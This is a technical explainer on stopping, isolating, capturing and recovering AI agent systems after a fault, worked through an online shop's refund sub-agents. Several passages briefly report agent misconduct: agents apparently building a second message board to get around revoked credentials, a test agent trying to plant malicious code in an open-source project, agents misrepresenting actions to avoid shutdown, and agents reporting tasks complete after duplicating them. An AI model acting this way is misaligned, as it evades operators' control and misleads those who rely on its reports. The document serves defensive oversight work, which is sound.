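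MeriTalk, which covers government technology, reports that participants also saw a conflict between keeping prompts, outputs and tool records and protecting the sensitive information in them. The refund transcripts contain customers' names and purchases, and a copy of a sub-agent's memory may contain a working key to the payment service. The shop can encrypt the evidence, limit who may open it and replace any key the copy exposes. If the shop removed customers' details from the only copy, it could not use that copy to check who received what. NIST plans to examine how logging should change to support investigations of AI incidents. It may then update or add to its guidance on logs, including guidance on forensic evidence, but it has set no deadline.

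### Why a replay may turn out differently

If an investigator gives a sub-agent's saved transcript back to the model to see whether it repeats a mistaken refund, the model may choose a different refund, because most systems pick each word partly at random. Even with that randomness turned down, tiny rounding differences on the provider's servers can occasionally change a word, and every later word depends on it.

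The model or the information it works from may also have changed. The provider may have updated the model, the harness may have given it different instructions or tools, and a customer's order may look different than it did on the day of the refund. If the transcript contains a summary, the model won't see what the summary left out.

Guo and colleagues faced the same difficulty when they compared Planarian with other methods. To test each method on identical work, they recorded each agent's tool calls once and repeated those calls under each method instead of asking the model again. This reproduces the agent's actions but not the reasons for them. When the shop replays refund calls, it must send them to a simulated payment service that returns the recorded replies, or it will refund the customers again.

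To study the model's choices, the investigator has to run the same transcript many times, without giving the model access to any real tool. If the model would make a certain mistake in one attempt out of ten, the investigator would have a 90% chance of missing it with one replay, about 35% with ten (0.9¹⁰), and about 4% with thirty. If the mistake never appears, it may be rare, or the replay may lack something that the sub-agent had in the original run.

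## Isolating the agents, and the order of the steps

Freezing a sub-agent preserves its memory for capture. Isolating it is a separate step, which involves closing its connections, cancelling its keys and cutting its link to the model. No single one of these measures isolates the sub-agent completely, and taking one at the wrong moment can destroy information the shop needs, such as the replies to its four unfinished refunds.

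### What official guidance asks for

On 20 August 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's adviser on computer security, published interim advice on AI agents after several incidents in which AI systems took unauthorised actions. Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, reports that organisations should always be able to "pull the plug" on their agents immediately. Stopping the AI process may not be enough, so the NCSC also wants controls that quickly restrict network access and cut the connection between the agents and the servers running their model. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that formal guidance will eventually replace this advice.

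In May 2026, the NCSC and five other agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States issued longer joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). Most of its containment measures have to be in place before an incident. It says operators should put high-risk agents in separate zones, give agents no write access to logs, and configure systems to stop and ask a person when a situation is uncertain. Developers should make it possible to interrupt an agent during a task. The guidance doesn't set an order for halting, capturing and isolating, so the shop has to work one out based on its own costs.

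### Cutting the network

The simplest network cut is a firewall rule that blocks new connections. Many firewalls decide whether to allow a connection when it opens, then let its later traffic through. Programs that send frequent requests often keep one connection open, because setting up a new one takes time. If each refund sub-agent sends all its refunds over one open connection, blocking new connections stops none of the refunds, and the shop keeps losing $40 a second. The server won't close these connections for inactivity either, because they are never idle for more than three seconds.

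The firewall can also drop open connections. If it resets a connection, the sub-agent gets an error immediately and may try again. If it silently discards the traffic, the sub-agent waits until its own time limit, which could be minutes away. Either way, the payment service can still complete any refund it has accepted, but its reply no longer reaches the sub-agent.

The more access the agents had, the more there is to cut off. *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026) describes the four levels of network access in the NCSC's advice. The last column of the table adds what each level would mean in an emergency.

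| Level | What the agent can reach | What the operator has to cut |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The whole internet | Every route, including ones nobody has listed |
| 2 | An approved list of destinations | The entries on the list |
| 3 | Only the service that runs its model | One link |
| 4 | Nothing outside the sandbox, which also contains the model | No outside link, so the operator has to stop the model itself |

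Sub-agents that contact the payment service themselves need level 2. They could work at level 3 if a program outside the sandbox sent the refunds for them. The operator could then stop all payments by closing that program.

The emergency rule should block requests meant only to read outside pages, as well as those that send data to them. Heaton points out that an agent with read-only access can leak private data by including it in the web address it visits. Fetching a page can also trigger an action at the other end, such as a password reset.

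The operator also has to check that the block works. Scientific American reports that Anthropic and Meta accidentally connected some of their AI tests to the internet. At the shop, the controller can check by trying to reach the payment service from inside the sandbox. It should use a harmless status query in case the block has failed.

### Revoking credentials

The NCSC uses "blast radius" to mean everything an agent could damage if it malfunctioned. Turner reports that this includes the agent's credentials, such as API keys (which identify a program to a service), SSH keys (which let the agent log in to other machines), and sessions that are already logged in. Some revocations take effect sooner than others because services check credentials at different times.

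If the payment service looks up the key on every request, revoking the key takes effect at the next request. Many services instead accept a signed token that contains its own expiry time. The service checks only the signature and the time, so a revoked token keeps working until it expires. Similarly, a server normally checks an SSH key only at login, so removing the key doesn't end a session that is already open.

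Suppose the ten refund sub-agents use signed tokens that last five minutes and renew them at evenly spread times. Once the shop revokes their access, they can't renew. But the queue empties in thirty seconds, and in that time an average of 10 × 30/300 = 1 sub-agent loses its token. The other nine finish the queue a second or two later than all ten would have, so the revocation stops almost none of the refunds. To stop most of them, the tokens would have to last only a few seconds, like the shortest leases.

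The shop's own software can also keep accepting a permission after it has been withdrawn. The joint guidance warns that if a system checks permissions only when it starts, an attacker can exploit a stale "allow" decision. In one scenario, an attacker takes over a scheduling component used by a customer-support agent. The agent keeps relying on cached permissions, and the attacker moves on to neighbouring billing and refund agents. The guidance recommends checking every request with a central service. Revocation then takes effect quickly, but if the central service fails, either every agent stops or somebody has to let requests through unchecked.

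Turner describes another approach in the NCSC's advice, in which a proxy adds the credential to each request so that the agent never holds it. The shop can then withdraw the payment key in one place. The NCSC also wants each agent to have its own identity. If all ten sub-agents share a key with the accounting agent, revoking that key to stop one sub-agent also stops the other nine and the accounting agent.

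The controller should have its own key that can look up refunds but not issue them. Otherwise, the shop might revoke the only key it could use to find out from the payment service what happened to the four refunds in flight.

Agents may also find a way around a revocation. OpenAI's agents seem to have done this when they built a second message board in July 2026, because Scientific American reports that the company had also revoked credentials.

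### Closing the gateway and the link to the model

The gateway in front of the payment service can distinguish new refunds from replies to earlier ones, so it can block the refunds and still let the replies through, whereas a firewall that drops the whole connection blocks both.

The gateway may also have to let some requests out so that replies can come in. Under the Model Context Protocol's Tasks extension, for example, the harness has to request the result of a slow job, so the gateway must keep passing these status queries while it refuses new refunds. If the payment service reports results through a webhook, the shop has to keep the webhook address open but prevent incoming messages from starting a new agent.

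The gateway should log each reply before passing it on. The shop then has a record of the outcome even if the sub-agent that sent the request has frozen or died.

Closing the gateway may not stop a long transfer already under way, such as a file upload, unless the gateway can interrupt it.

Cutting the link to the model stops the agents from making new decisions. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the NCSC advises separating the agents, where possible, from the servers that run their model, which gives the operator a distinct link to cut.

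The harness can still run tool calls the model has already requested. If one reply asked for five refunds, the harness may send all five. A script the model wrote earlier may keep paying refunds in a loop without calling the model again. Some harnesses also switch to a backup provider when the first one doesn't answer, so the operator has to block the backup as well. Disabling the shop's account with the provider is quick, but it also stops any other agents that use the account, such as one answering customers' questions.

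Cutting the agents' link to the model can leave work half done. If Garg's sub-agent needed a new reply from the model to restore the other agents' uncommitted changes, cutting the link before that reply arrived would have left those changes set aside. The link should therefore stay up until the agents reach a safe point, unless the danger lies in the model's next decisions.

### How isolation interferes with halting and capture

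If the firewall drops all traffic while the four refunds are in flight, the harness's records can't show which refunds moved money. A capture taken at this point will be missing the same information.

The cut may also block the halt message, if the controller reaches the sub-agents over the network that the firewall has just closed. The sub-agents then can't pay anyone, but they can still do anything that needs only their own machine, including deleting files. When a lease expires, a sub-agent loses its permission to pay, but its process keeps running. Losing contact can also set off any program that starts work when an agent's signal disappears, so the controller has to disable such programs before it cuts anything.

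An isolated machine can't send captured state elsewhere for storage. A copy of several agents' memory may run to gigabytes, and if it stays on the machine where the agents ran, the shop loses it when someone wipes that machine. Recent log entries can also be lost, because programs often send logs in batches, and the last few seconds before isolation may exist only in the harness's memory. Those entries could include the ones for the four refunds in progress.

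The shop can avoid both problems with a management channel, a separate network path into each machine that the emergency block leaves open. The controller uses it to send the halt and fetch the captured state. Only the controller should be able to open connections on this channel, because agents could otherwise use it to escape their isolation. The channel also fits the joint guidance's advice to give agents no write access to logs, since a program outside the agents' zone can collect the records instead.

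A harness usually treats a lost connection as a temporary fault and retries after a pause. The retries fail harmlessly while the block is in place. But if someone lifts it for a minute to export a log, the waiting requests go out, and customers who have already received refunds may get second ones. The controller should stop the sub-agents and hold their retries before anyone restores a connection.

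### Four orders compared

The shop can begin by isolating the sub-agents, capturing their state, killing them, or refusing new refunds at the gateway. To compare these options, suppose the controller saves the ten sub-agents one at a time, taking 1.5 seconds for each, so the capture takes 15 seconds. The other steps are instant, and the other assumptions are the same as in the earlier comparison of stops.

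If the shop **isolates the agents first**, new refunds stop immediately. This costs $160, the same as the earlier hard stop, with $40 in expected overpayments and $120 for checking the four unknown outcomes. The shop can still capture the sub-agents' memory if it has a management channel.

**Capturing first** leaves the system running for 15 seconds, which costs 15 × $40 = $600. The four refunds in flight at the end add $80. The copies are also out of date, because the sub-agents complete thirty refunds during the capture.

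**Killing the processes first** also costs $160, and it destroys whatever was only in memory, which could include the only evidence of what a faulty tool was doing.

**Refusing new refunds first** avoids most of these losses:

1. At second 0, the controller closes the queue and tells the gateway to refuse new refunds but let replies in. It also switches off anything that would start replacement agents.
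2. It pauses the six sub-agents that are deciding. By second 2, the other four have their replies, and it pauses them too. If a reply is late, the controller waits until second 5, then pauses that sub-agent anyway and marks its request as unanswered.
3. From second 2 to second 17, it captures the paused sub-agents and checks that the copies have reached safe storage.
4. It isolates the sub-agents fully, by dropping their connections, revoking their credentials and cutting the link to the model.
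5. It ends the processes and confirms that nothing is left.

The four refunds in flight go through, with an expected overpayment of $80, and the shop knows the outcome of each one. The capture still takes 15 seconds, but no money moves during that time.

| First step | Refunds that still go through | Expected overpayment | Unknown outcomes | Total cost | What the capture contains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
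| Isolate | 2 | $40 | 4 | $160 | Memory and files, without the replies |
| Capture | 34 | $680 | 0 | $680 | Memory and files, up to 15 seconds out of date |
| Kill | 2 | $40 | 4 | $160 | Only what was on disk |
| Refuse new refunds | 4 | $80 | 0 | $80 | Memory and files, with the replies |

The result depends on the gateway closing quickly. The running system loses $80 in two seconds, so isolating first is cheaper if closing the gateway takes over two seconds longer than cutting the network. It is also cheaper if each wrong refund overpays by more than $240, the same threshold as for the hard stop.

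The shop can reduce the cost of isolating by choosing where to cut. If the gateway keeps its own connection to the payment service and logs the replies, the firewall can cut the sub-agents off from the gateway while the four refunds still go through and are recorded. The total is again $80. The gateway is worth building this way because the operator then loses much less by cutting the network too early.

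The controller should start early on any cut that is slow to take effect. A five-minute token keeps working for up to five minutes after revocation, so waiting until second 17 to revoke it only gives somebody longer to use it. The controller can stop renewing the sub-agents' tokens at second 0, as long as they don't need new ones to collect their replies. It should wait until step 4 to make any revocation that would break a status query.

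### When to cut the network first

Waiting for replies is wrong when an agent is attacking somebody else's system. An attack often proceeds in steps, and each reply, such as an accepted password or a list of files, may give the agent what it needs for the next step, so letting replies in for two more seconds could advance the attack.

AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, found agents doing something like this in its own tests. It had allowed internet access and disabled the model providers' cyber safeguards to test the limits of what the models could do. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* reports that, across ten test runs, researchers identified 19 instances of agents acting autonomously in ways that involved real people or organisations. In the most serious, an agent tried to plant malicious code in an open-source project whose software other people could have installed. A human maintainer refused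 to approve the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

Cutting the network would have stopped such an agent from trying again, but the code it had already submitted would still have been waiting for approval. The operator also has to warn the agent's targets. Turner reports that the NCSC wants organisations to make their agents' traffic easy to trace, for instance by using internet addresses that outsiders can look up. A target can then contact the operator or block the traffic.

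A data leak is just as urgent. Suppose a refund sub-agent began uploading customer records before the gateway closed. It uploads 500 records a second, and each exposed record costs the shop $1. Waiting two seconds for the refund replies would cost $1,000, while cutting off all ten sub-agents would leave four unknown outcomes, costing $120. A better option is to cut off only the uploading sub-agent, which leaves at most one unknown outcome, and handle the other nine through the gateway. The shop can do this only if it can identify and isolate each sub-agent separately.

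The gateway is also the wrong place to start if agents can bypass it. In that case, the controller should freeze every process it can and cut the network at the same time. A sub-agent with its own key to the payment service can keep paying until the controller pauses it, and one that the controller can't reach may continue for much longer.

Freezing from outside also helps if an agent might resist, because a frozen process can't react. The joint guidance warns that an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid being shut down. A refusal at the gateway could alert such an agent while it could still delete files or try another route.

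Some agents run on another company's servers, where the shop can't freeze anything. It can only close the routes it controls and ask the other company to stop the process. Until that company confirms the process has stopped, the shop should assume the agent is still running and can use any token that hasn't expired.

| Situation | First step | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| The agents are faulty, and every effect passes through the gateway | Refuse new effects and let replies in | Pause, capture, isolate, end the processes |
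| An agent is attacking an outside system or leaking data | Cut that agent's network access in both directions | Freeze it, warn those affected, capture, end the process |
| Agents can bypass the gateway or may resist | Freeze them from outside and cut the network together | Capture through the management channel, revoke credentials, end the processes |
| The controller can't freeze the agent | Cut its routes and revoke its credentials | Ask the company running it to stop it, and wait for tokens and leases to expire |

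During an attack, there may be no time to disable programs that start work when a signal is lost. The operator may then have to cut the network anyway and stop whatever those programs start.

The shop should make these choices before an incident, because spending twenty seconds studying the table during one would cost it $800. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that OpenAI overhauled its response system after the Hugging Face incident and is aiming for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues." The joint guidance recommends the more limited step of automatically restricting an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly.

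The shop could start by automating only the closing of the queue and the gateway. A false alarm would then delay about two refunds a second until someone reopened them, which is little harm compared with the losses from a real fault. Ending the processes is harder to reverse, so a named person should decide whether to do it, and can take a few minutes to decide because the gateway is already closed. If the alert is about an attack on an outside system, the controller should cut the network without waiting for anyone, because a few minutes may be enough for the attack to succeed.

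## Settling the actions that were in flight

Isolating the refund sub-agents prevents new payments, but the shop still doesn't know which earlier requests went through. Suppose it used a hard stop when the payment service had already accepted two of the four requests in flight. Two of the four customers have their money, but the sub-agents' records look the same for all four. Before restarting, the shop has to find out who got paid, pay the customers it still owes, and correct any refunds that were too large.

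### Why one check may not be enough

A lost request and a lost reply look the same to the sender. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, adds a third possibility: the request may still be waiting and take effect later. If the shop checks ten seconds after the stop, finds no refund for customer 17 and sends a new one, the original may still go through a minute later, giving the customer two refunds.

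Li proves that checking alone can't rule this out. Until a delayed request takes effect, every check gives the same answer as if the request had vanished. A program that always finishes the job within an hour has to resend a vanished request within that hour. If the request is instead delayed for more than an hour, the program sees the same evidence, so it resends the request and pays twice. The proof assumes that the service neither recognises repeats nor limits the delay, so the shop needs a service that does at least one of these.

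To see how often this happens to agents, Li built six simulated services, including billing, email and support tickets, and told the agents to perform each action exactly once. When an action had succeeded but its reply was lost, the six strongest models repeated it in 0.5% of runs, because they checked first. When an action took effect 90 seconds after the request, the same models repeated it in 56% of runs. Across all the models and faults in the main experiment, agents that had repeated an action still reported the task as completed 90% of the time. The shop therefore can't use an agent's final report to decide who has been paid.

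### Sorting the actions

The controller can sort everything the stop interrupted into five groups.

| State | Example at the shop | Evidence that settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Never sent | A sub-agent chose an amount, but the harness sent nothing | The gateway has no record of the request, and its new fencing number will block a late arrival |
| Refused | The payment service rejected a closed card | A reply stating that nothing happened and nothing will |
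| Completed | The customer has the money | The payment service's final record, including the amount |
| Partly completed | A batch of twelve refunds stopped after five | A record of each refund in the batch |
| Unknown | The request went out and no clear reply came back | None yet |

Some replies don't show whether an action happened. In Li's services, "too many requests" meant that the action had not happened, but a service could return a general server error even after completing the action. An acknowledgement may also mean only that the service received the request. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates replies that confirm a final outcome from those that confirm only receipt. The paper also treats query results with caution, because a list of payments may be out of date, or may be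 accurate while an older request is still pending.

For a partly completed batch, the shop should keep the refunds that went through and send only the missing ones. If the service returns a single error for the whole batch and doesn't show the individual refunds, the outcome of all twelve is unknown.

Under the rule in *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026), a retry is justified if either the evidence shows that the original attempt has ended without effect and can't take effect later, or the receiver guarantees that a repeat will do nothing. A retry that meets neither condition is unjustified even if it happens to cause no harm.

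### Writing down the action before sending it

The controller can find the unknown refunds quickly if the harness logs each call before running it, as Joshi recommends. An intent log of this kind takes four steps:

1. Before sending a refund, the harness writes down the customer, the amount, the version of the refund rule and a unique label for the refund.
2. It sends the request with that label.
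3. When the reply arrives, it adds the outcome to the entry.
4. After a halt, the controller lists every entry with no outcome and compares it with the records of the gateway and the payment service.

A crash between steps 1 and 2 leaves an entry for a refund that the harness never sent, which the gateway's records can settle.

*Agent libOS* matches stored intentions with receipts in a similar way, but it doesn't claim to guarantee that each action happens exactly once. The shop can use the log to find which refunds to ask about, but it has to get the answers from the payment service.

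### Repeating a request safely

If the payment service recognises the label, the label works as an idempotency key, and the controller can repeat a request without paying twice. For customer 17, this works as follows:

1. The harness creates a key for the refund and saves it in the intent log.
2. The payment service receives the request, and records the key and accepts the refund in one indivisible step.
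3. The reply is lost.
4. The controller sends the same request again with the same key.
5. The service finds the key and returns the original outcome. If the first request never arrived, the service pays the refund now.

Two of the shop's four unknown requests have gone through, so the three possible responses have different results.

| Response | The two customers already paid | The two customers not yet paid | Refunds issued |
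|---|---|---|---|
| Retry without a key | Each gets a second refund | Each gets one refund | 6 |
| Retry with the original key | Each keeps one refund | Each gets one refund | 4 |
| Do nothing | Each keeps one refund | Neither gets a refund | 2 |

Li found no duplicates among 432 delayed requests that agents retried with the original key. In 56 other cases, the agent had sent its first attempt without a key, and 68% of these produced duplicates. In two more, the agent made up a new key for the retry, and both produced duplicates.

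The shop's harness should attach the key, because a model may choose the wrong one. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Luna a valid key and an invalid one. The model recovered safely with the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt called the invalid key an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the prompt called it a "Candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6 models chose correctly every time, so not all models have this weakness.

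Keys also expire. The simulated service in *RetryBench* guarantees storage for only 24 hours. If the shop's payment service did the same and the shop investigated for two days before retrying, the old keys would no longer protect it from duplicate payments. The shop should settle payments whose outcome is unknown before it finishes the investigation.

The faulty refund rule adds a complication, because repeating the original requests exactly would pay the two remaining customers amounts that may be wrong. The expected overpayment is 2 × ¼ × $80 = $40. Li's billing service follows rules like those of the payment company Stripe, under which a repeated key with a different amount is rejected. If the shop's service does this too, the controller can send the corrected amount with the old key:

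- If the original refund was never accepted, the service pays the corrected amount. It will reject the original request if that arrives later with a different amount.
- If the service had already accepted a different amount, it rejects the new request. The controller then knows that it has an overpayment to correct.
- If the corrected amount is the same as the original, this is an ordinary safe retry.

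The retry needs the new fencing number, 42, to pass the gateway, but it must keep the old key. If the harness had built the fencing number into the key, every halt would change the keys and remove the protection.

### When the service has no keys

Some actions are harmless to repeat without a key. Setting a support ticket to "closed" twice has the same result as doing it once, but adding $50 to a customer's balance twice adds $100.

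For other actions, the shop can wait, provided the service guarantees a maximum delay. The earliest reliable check is at

time of request + maximum delay + time for the result to appear in the records.

If the payment service finishes or drops every request within five minutes, and its list of refunds can be up to two minutes out of date, the shop should check the list seven minutes after requesting a refund. If the refund is still missing, the service has dropped the request, and the shop can safely send a new one.

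The wait has to be long enough to cover the delay. When the true delay was 90 seconds, Li's agents finished the task without duplicates in 99% of runs if the harness allowed for 120 seconds, but in only 43% if it allowed for 60. When delays varied from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour raised success to 84%, but runs took 50 minutes on average. Keys attached by the harness worked better, with 94% success in a minute and a half.

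If the service offers neither keys nor a maximum delay, somebody has to ask the company that runs it whether the action went through. Agents in Li's tests caused fewer duplicates when a service gave them no way to check (13%) than when it gave them one (28% to 31%), because without a check they usually asked a human operator. That operator always knew what had happened, but a payment company's support desk may not. If nobody can find out, the shop has to decide which mistake would be easier to correct. A late refund is usually easier to correct than a double one, but sending an urgent safety warning twice is better than not sending it.

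The harness should not retry such actions automatically. In Li's tests, adding ordinary automatic retries reduced the share of runs in which everything happened exactly once from 72% to 50%, because the software repeated the action before the model had detected a problem.

Simple rules may be enough for choosing between these options. In simulations by Zhu and colleagues, a planning program that looked several steps ahead safely completed 28 of 37 cases, the same number as two sets of fixed rules. Its advice did help two small language models, which completed 30 of 58 cases with it and 9 without. But the planner had complete information about how the simulated services could fail, which the shop won't have about a real payment service.

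### Undoing completed actions

Once the shop knows which refunds went through, it can correct the wrong ones with compensation, a new action that offsets an earlier one. Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed an organised way of doing this, called a saga, in 1987. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes how a saga breaks a long job into smaller transactions, each with an action that can undo its effects. If a later step fails, the system compensates for the earlier ones.

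The order of undoing steps matters when one step depends on another. Suppose the shop moves money into a refund account and then pays a customer from it. To undo this, the shop should reclaim the payment before moving the money back out of the account. Otherwise, the account could run short while the shop waits for the customer's money. The 1,200 refunds in the next example don't depend on one another, so the shop can correct them in any order.

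Compensation can also fail. If a request to reclaim $80 times out, the shop again doesn't know whether it went through, so each reclaim needs its own entry in the intent log and its own key. The system should also report failures to a person. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) labels a cancelled job "clean" if every compensation succeeded, "leaked" if an irreversible action had already gone out, and "unresolved" if, for example, a compensation failed.

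The shop can't unsend the email. It can send a correction, but the customer may already have acted on the first message. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) also notes that when several agents' actions are interleaved, undoing one agent's work may require coordination with the others.

Even successful compensation leaves a record of what happened. Li counts a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it, because the customer was still charged twice.

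### Correcting ten minutes of refunds

Suppose new refund requests kept the queue full and nobody noticed the faulty rule for ten minutes. At two refunds a second, the sub-agents would have issued 2 × 600 = 1,200 refunds. A quarter of them, 300, would have overpaid by $80 each, or $24,000 in total.

Reversing all 1,200 refunds would be a mistake because 900 were correct. The shop should apply the corrected rule to each order and compare the result with what the payment service paid. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, recommends linking every outside effect to the records that justified it, so that a bad record can be traced to a limited list of effects to correct. With the rule's version in the intent log, the shop can find the 1,200 refunds immediately and then check them for the 300 wrong ones.

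What it can do about those 300 depends on what has happened since.

| Situation | Possible correction | What may prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| The payment service hasn't finished the refund | Ask it to cancel, then pay the right amount | The refund may finish before the cancellation arrives |
| The customer has the money | Ask for $80 back | The customer may have spent it or may disagree |
| The shop owes the customer another refund | Agree to deduct $80 from it | Somebody may already have paid it |
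| The customer can't be reached or won't pay | Write off the $80 | Nothing, but the shop bears the loss |

Other people may also have started fixing the problem. Suppose support staff responding to complaints have already reclaimed 40 of the 300 overpayments by hand. If the controller reclaims all 300, it takes 40 × $80 = $3,200 from customers who no longer owe anything. The controller should check each customer's current balance immediately before acting, and staff should stop making manual corrections while it runs.

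The accounting agent may have moved $24,000 too much to cover the refunds, and a manager may have used the inflated total in a report. Reclaiming money from customers doesn't correct either error, so the shop needs to tell everyone who used that total.

Some overpayments may not be worth pursuing. If trying to reclaim $80 takes $30 of staff time, the shop can expect to gain only if its chance of success is above 30 ÷ 80 = 37.5%. An automatic request would cost less, but customers who did nothing wrong may resent it.

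### Systems that offer agents undo and transactions

Several research systems try to do this for agents. SagaLLM has a language model plan a job and work out a compensating action for each step, then runs the compensating actions in reverse order if the job fails. *POLAR* (2026) describes STRATUS, in which an "Undo Agent" keeps a stack of completed actions and reverses them if a measure of severity shows that a repair attempt has gone wrong.

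Perera and colleagues object that SagaLLM relies on a model to find the compensating actions, and the model may get them wrong. Their system, RAC, logs every tool call. When a call fails, RAC retries it if the fault seems temporary, then looks for an alternative, and finally undoes the earlier calls in reverse order. They report that on complex problems RAC was at least 1.5 to 8 times better in time and tokens than recovery methods that rely on a language model.

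If the developer hasn't supplied a compensating action, RAC prompts a model for one. If it still finds none, it treats the tool as having no side effects, which could be badly wrong for a payment tool. In a case like the shop's, RAC might also treat a halt as an ordinary failure and look for another way to pay the customer, so the controller would have to switch off this recovery before closing the gateway.

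Atomix carries out reversible actions at once and compensates for them if the job fails, but it tries to hold back irreversible ones, such as emails and transfers, until the job is ready to finish. Mohammadi and colleagues tested it on 30 simulated retail tasks, with a 30% chance of a fault in each tool call. Atomix finished 17 tasks cleanly (57%). A method that returns to a checkpoint and replays the work finished 16 (53%), and six other methods finished between 0% and 7%. In a separate test, Atomix held back all 500 emails that should not have been sent and released all 500 valid ones.

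A delay like this would help the shop even without the rest of Atomix. If the gateway held every refund for a minute, it would normally be holding 120 refunds. Someone who pressed Stop could discard them all, preventing an expected overpayment of 120 × ¼ × $80 = $2,400. The delay would make every customer wait an extra minute for a refund. *Cordon* (2026) describes a similar system that holds outside effects until it has checked the whole job against the user's intent, the agent's authority and the applicable policy. The check would catch the faulty refund rule only if it compared the amounts with something other than that rule.

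Atomix depends on developers labelling each tool correctly. If they label refunds as reversible, Atomix sends refunds immediately. The prototype runs as a single program, and the paper doesn't claim that it guarantees exactly one effect after every crash.

These ideas have barely reached the tools people use. In *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, Hapuarachchi (2026) examined public evidence on 38 agent systems in general use and 12 research systems. None of the 38 offered compensation for an agent's effects on outside services. Hapuarachchi found 128 reports of people using recovery features in real work. The features recovered the work fully in 19 cases and partly in 54. They failed in 45, and the other 10 were unclear. One user of the programming agent Kilo Code found that its "revert" command undid the main agent's edits but left its sub-agents' edits in place.

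The numbers don't measure how often failures occur, because most of the reports came from public issue trackers, where people write mainly when something breaks. Hapuarachchi is also a co-author of RAC, but the absence of compensation in ordinary harnesses doesn't depend on his rating of it.

### What to tell a resumed agent

When a sub-agent resumes, its model has only the information the harness puts in the transcript. Joshi lists cases in which a harness misreports what happened, such as by recording a stopped call as "denied, do not retry". This mistake is easy to make at the shop because the gateway refuses requests from sub-agents that were still deciding when the halt began. A log may therefore show "refused" for a customer who is owed money. The harness has to distinguish a refusal caused by the halt from a decision not to pay that customer.

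| What happened | What the harness should tell the model | What the sub-agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| The halt came before the refund was sent, or the gateway blocked it | "Not run because the system was stopped. Nobody refused this refund." | Calculate the refund again with the corrected rule |
| A person or the payment service refused it | "Refused", with the reason | Leave it, or pass it to a person |
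| The refund went through | "Completed", with the amount and reference | Not repeat it |
| Part of a batch went through | The outcome of each refund | Deal only with those still owed |
| Nobody knows | "Outcome unknown. Do not repeat." | Leave the refund to the controller or a person |

After a crash, Joshi's harness still labels calls that never started as "unknown". This is safer than labelling a payment with an unknown outcome as "not run", but it creates unnecessary checks. Joshi also describes a stricter option, in which the agent can't continue until a person resolves the unknown outcome. This seems worth the delay for payments.

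The message shouldn't overstate what the harness can do. In one of Li's tests, the harness told GPT-6 Sol that the harness would check before any identical retry. When requests were delayed, the model asked a human for help in 3% of runs instead of 12%, and duplicates rose from 50% to 71%, because the check couldn't detect requests that were still on their way.

*Safe to Resume?* (2026) warns that an agent restored from an old checkpoint can lose its record of effects that still exist outside the system. Before the model makes another decision, the controller should add to the transcript every later refund and anything that RAC or a similar system has undone. In an example from Perera and colleagues, an agent about to charge a customer for changing a booking needs to be told that the change has been cancelled.

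Resuming can repeat an action even when the model has the right information. Restate's software replays completed steps from its records without running them again, but it retries any step without a recorded result, so a payment interrupted halfway still needs its original key. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) reports a live test in which a person approved an action and the tool ran once. When the tester resumed the same job with an edited decision, the software reused the first decision and ran the tool again with the old value. If the shop corrected a refund this way, the customer could receive the wrong amount twice. The shop should create a new task for the corrected refund and have the harness attach the original key.

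## Restarting after every agent has stopped at once

A single sub-agent can resume safely if its transcript correctly records what happened during the halt. Restarting the whole system requires more, because each agent also relied on components that are no longer running, such as the orchestrator that assigned its work and the controller that renewed its lease. Some of these components may need each other to start.

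### What changes during an hour's halt

Suppose the shop has been halted for an hour and has corrected its refund rule. The sub-agents had been paying customers only after the accounting agent confirmed that the refund account held enough money. The accounting agent used the sub-agents' latest refund total to decide how much to move. This loop caused no trouble while the system was running, because there was always an earlier total to work from. If nobody restores that total at restart, the two sides wait for each other indefinitely, and no log shows an error. The controller can break the loop by giving the accounting agent a total from the payment service's records, but only if somebody has written down what each agent needs before it can start.

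The main orchestrator and its standby may also start together. If neither has received a signal from the other, both may claim the same refunds. The controller should therefore choose one orchestrator and give the current fencing number, 42, only to that orchestrator's sub-agents. If the standby has to take over later, the controller raises the number to 43 and the gateway refuses requests that carry 42. Idempotency keys help here only if both orchestrators use the key saved with each refund.

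Every lease lapsed during the hour, and the shop revoked the payment keys when it isolated the agents, so all the agents need new permissions at once. If the controller grants all the leases in the same second, they will also need renewing in the same second. With 1,000 agents that renew ten-second leases halfway through, the controller would get 1,000 requests in one second and none for the next four, instead of an average of 200 spread across each second. It can spread out the renewals by making the first leases slightly different lengths.

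Saved plans may be out of date. For example, a sub-agent may have decided before the halt to refund a customer for a missing parcel, but since then the parcel may have arrived or a member of staff may have paid the customer by hand. The sub-agent should read the order again before acting on any earlier decision, including one that a person approved before the halt.

Meanwhile, customers have continued to ask for refunds. If 1.5 requests arrive each second, 5,400 are waiting after an hour. The ten sub-agents can pay two refunds a second, which leaves them only half a refund a second to spare for the backlog, so clearing it takes 5,400 ÷ 0.5 = 10,800 seconds, or three hours. In general,

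time to clear the backlog = length of halt × arrival rate ÷ (capacity − arrival rate).

If 1.9 requests arrived each second, the backlog from the same one-hour halt would take 19 hours to clear. Customers who hear nothing may ask again, adding duplicate refund requests to the queue. The people running other services that depend on the agents, such as a help desk that promises refunds within a minute, also need to know about the delay.

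### When every agent asks its model at once

The harness sends the model the whole conversation with every request. While an agent is working, the provider's servers can often reuse saved results for the part they have already processed, so each new request adds only a little work. After a long halt, the servers have usually discarded those results, and the model has to process the full transcript again.

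Ten sub-agents restarting at once wouldn't strain a large provider. But if 1,000 agents must each re-read 80,000 tokens, servers that process 400,000 tokens a second would take 200 seconds to process all 80 million.

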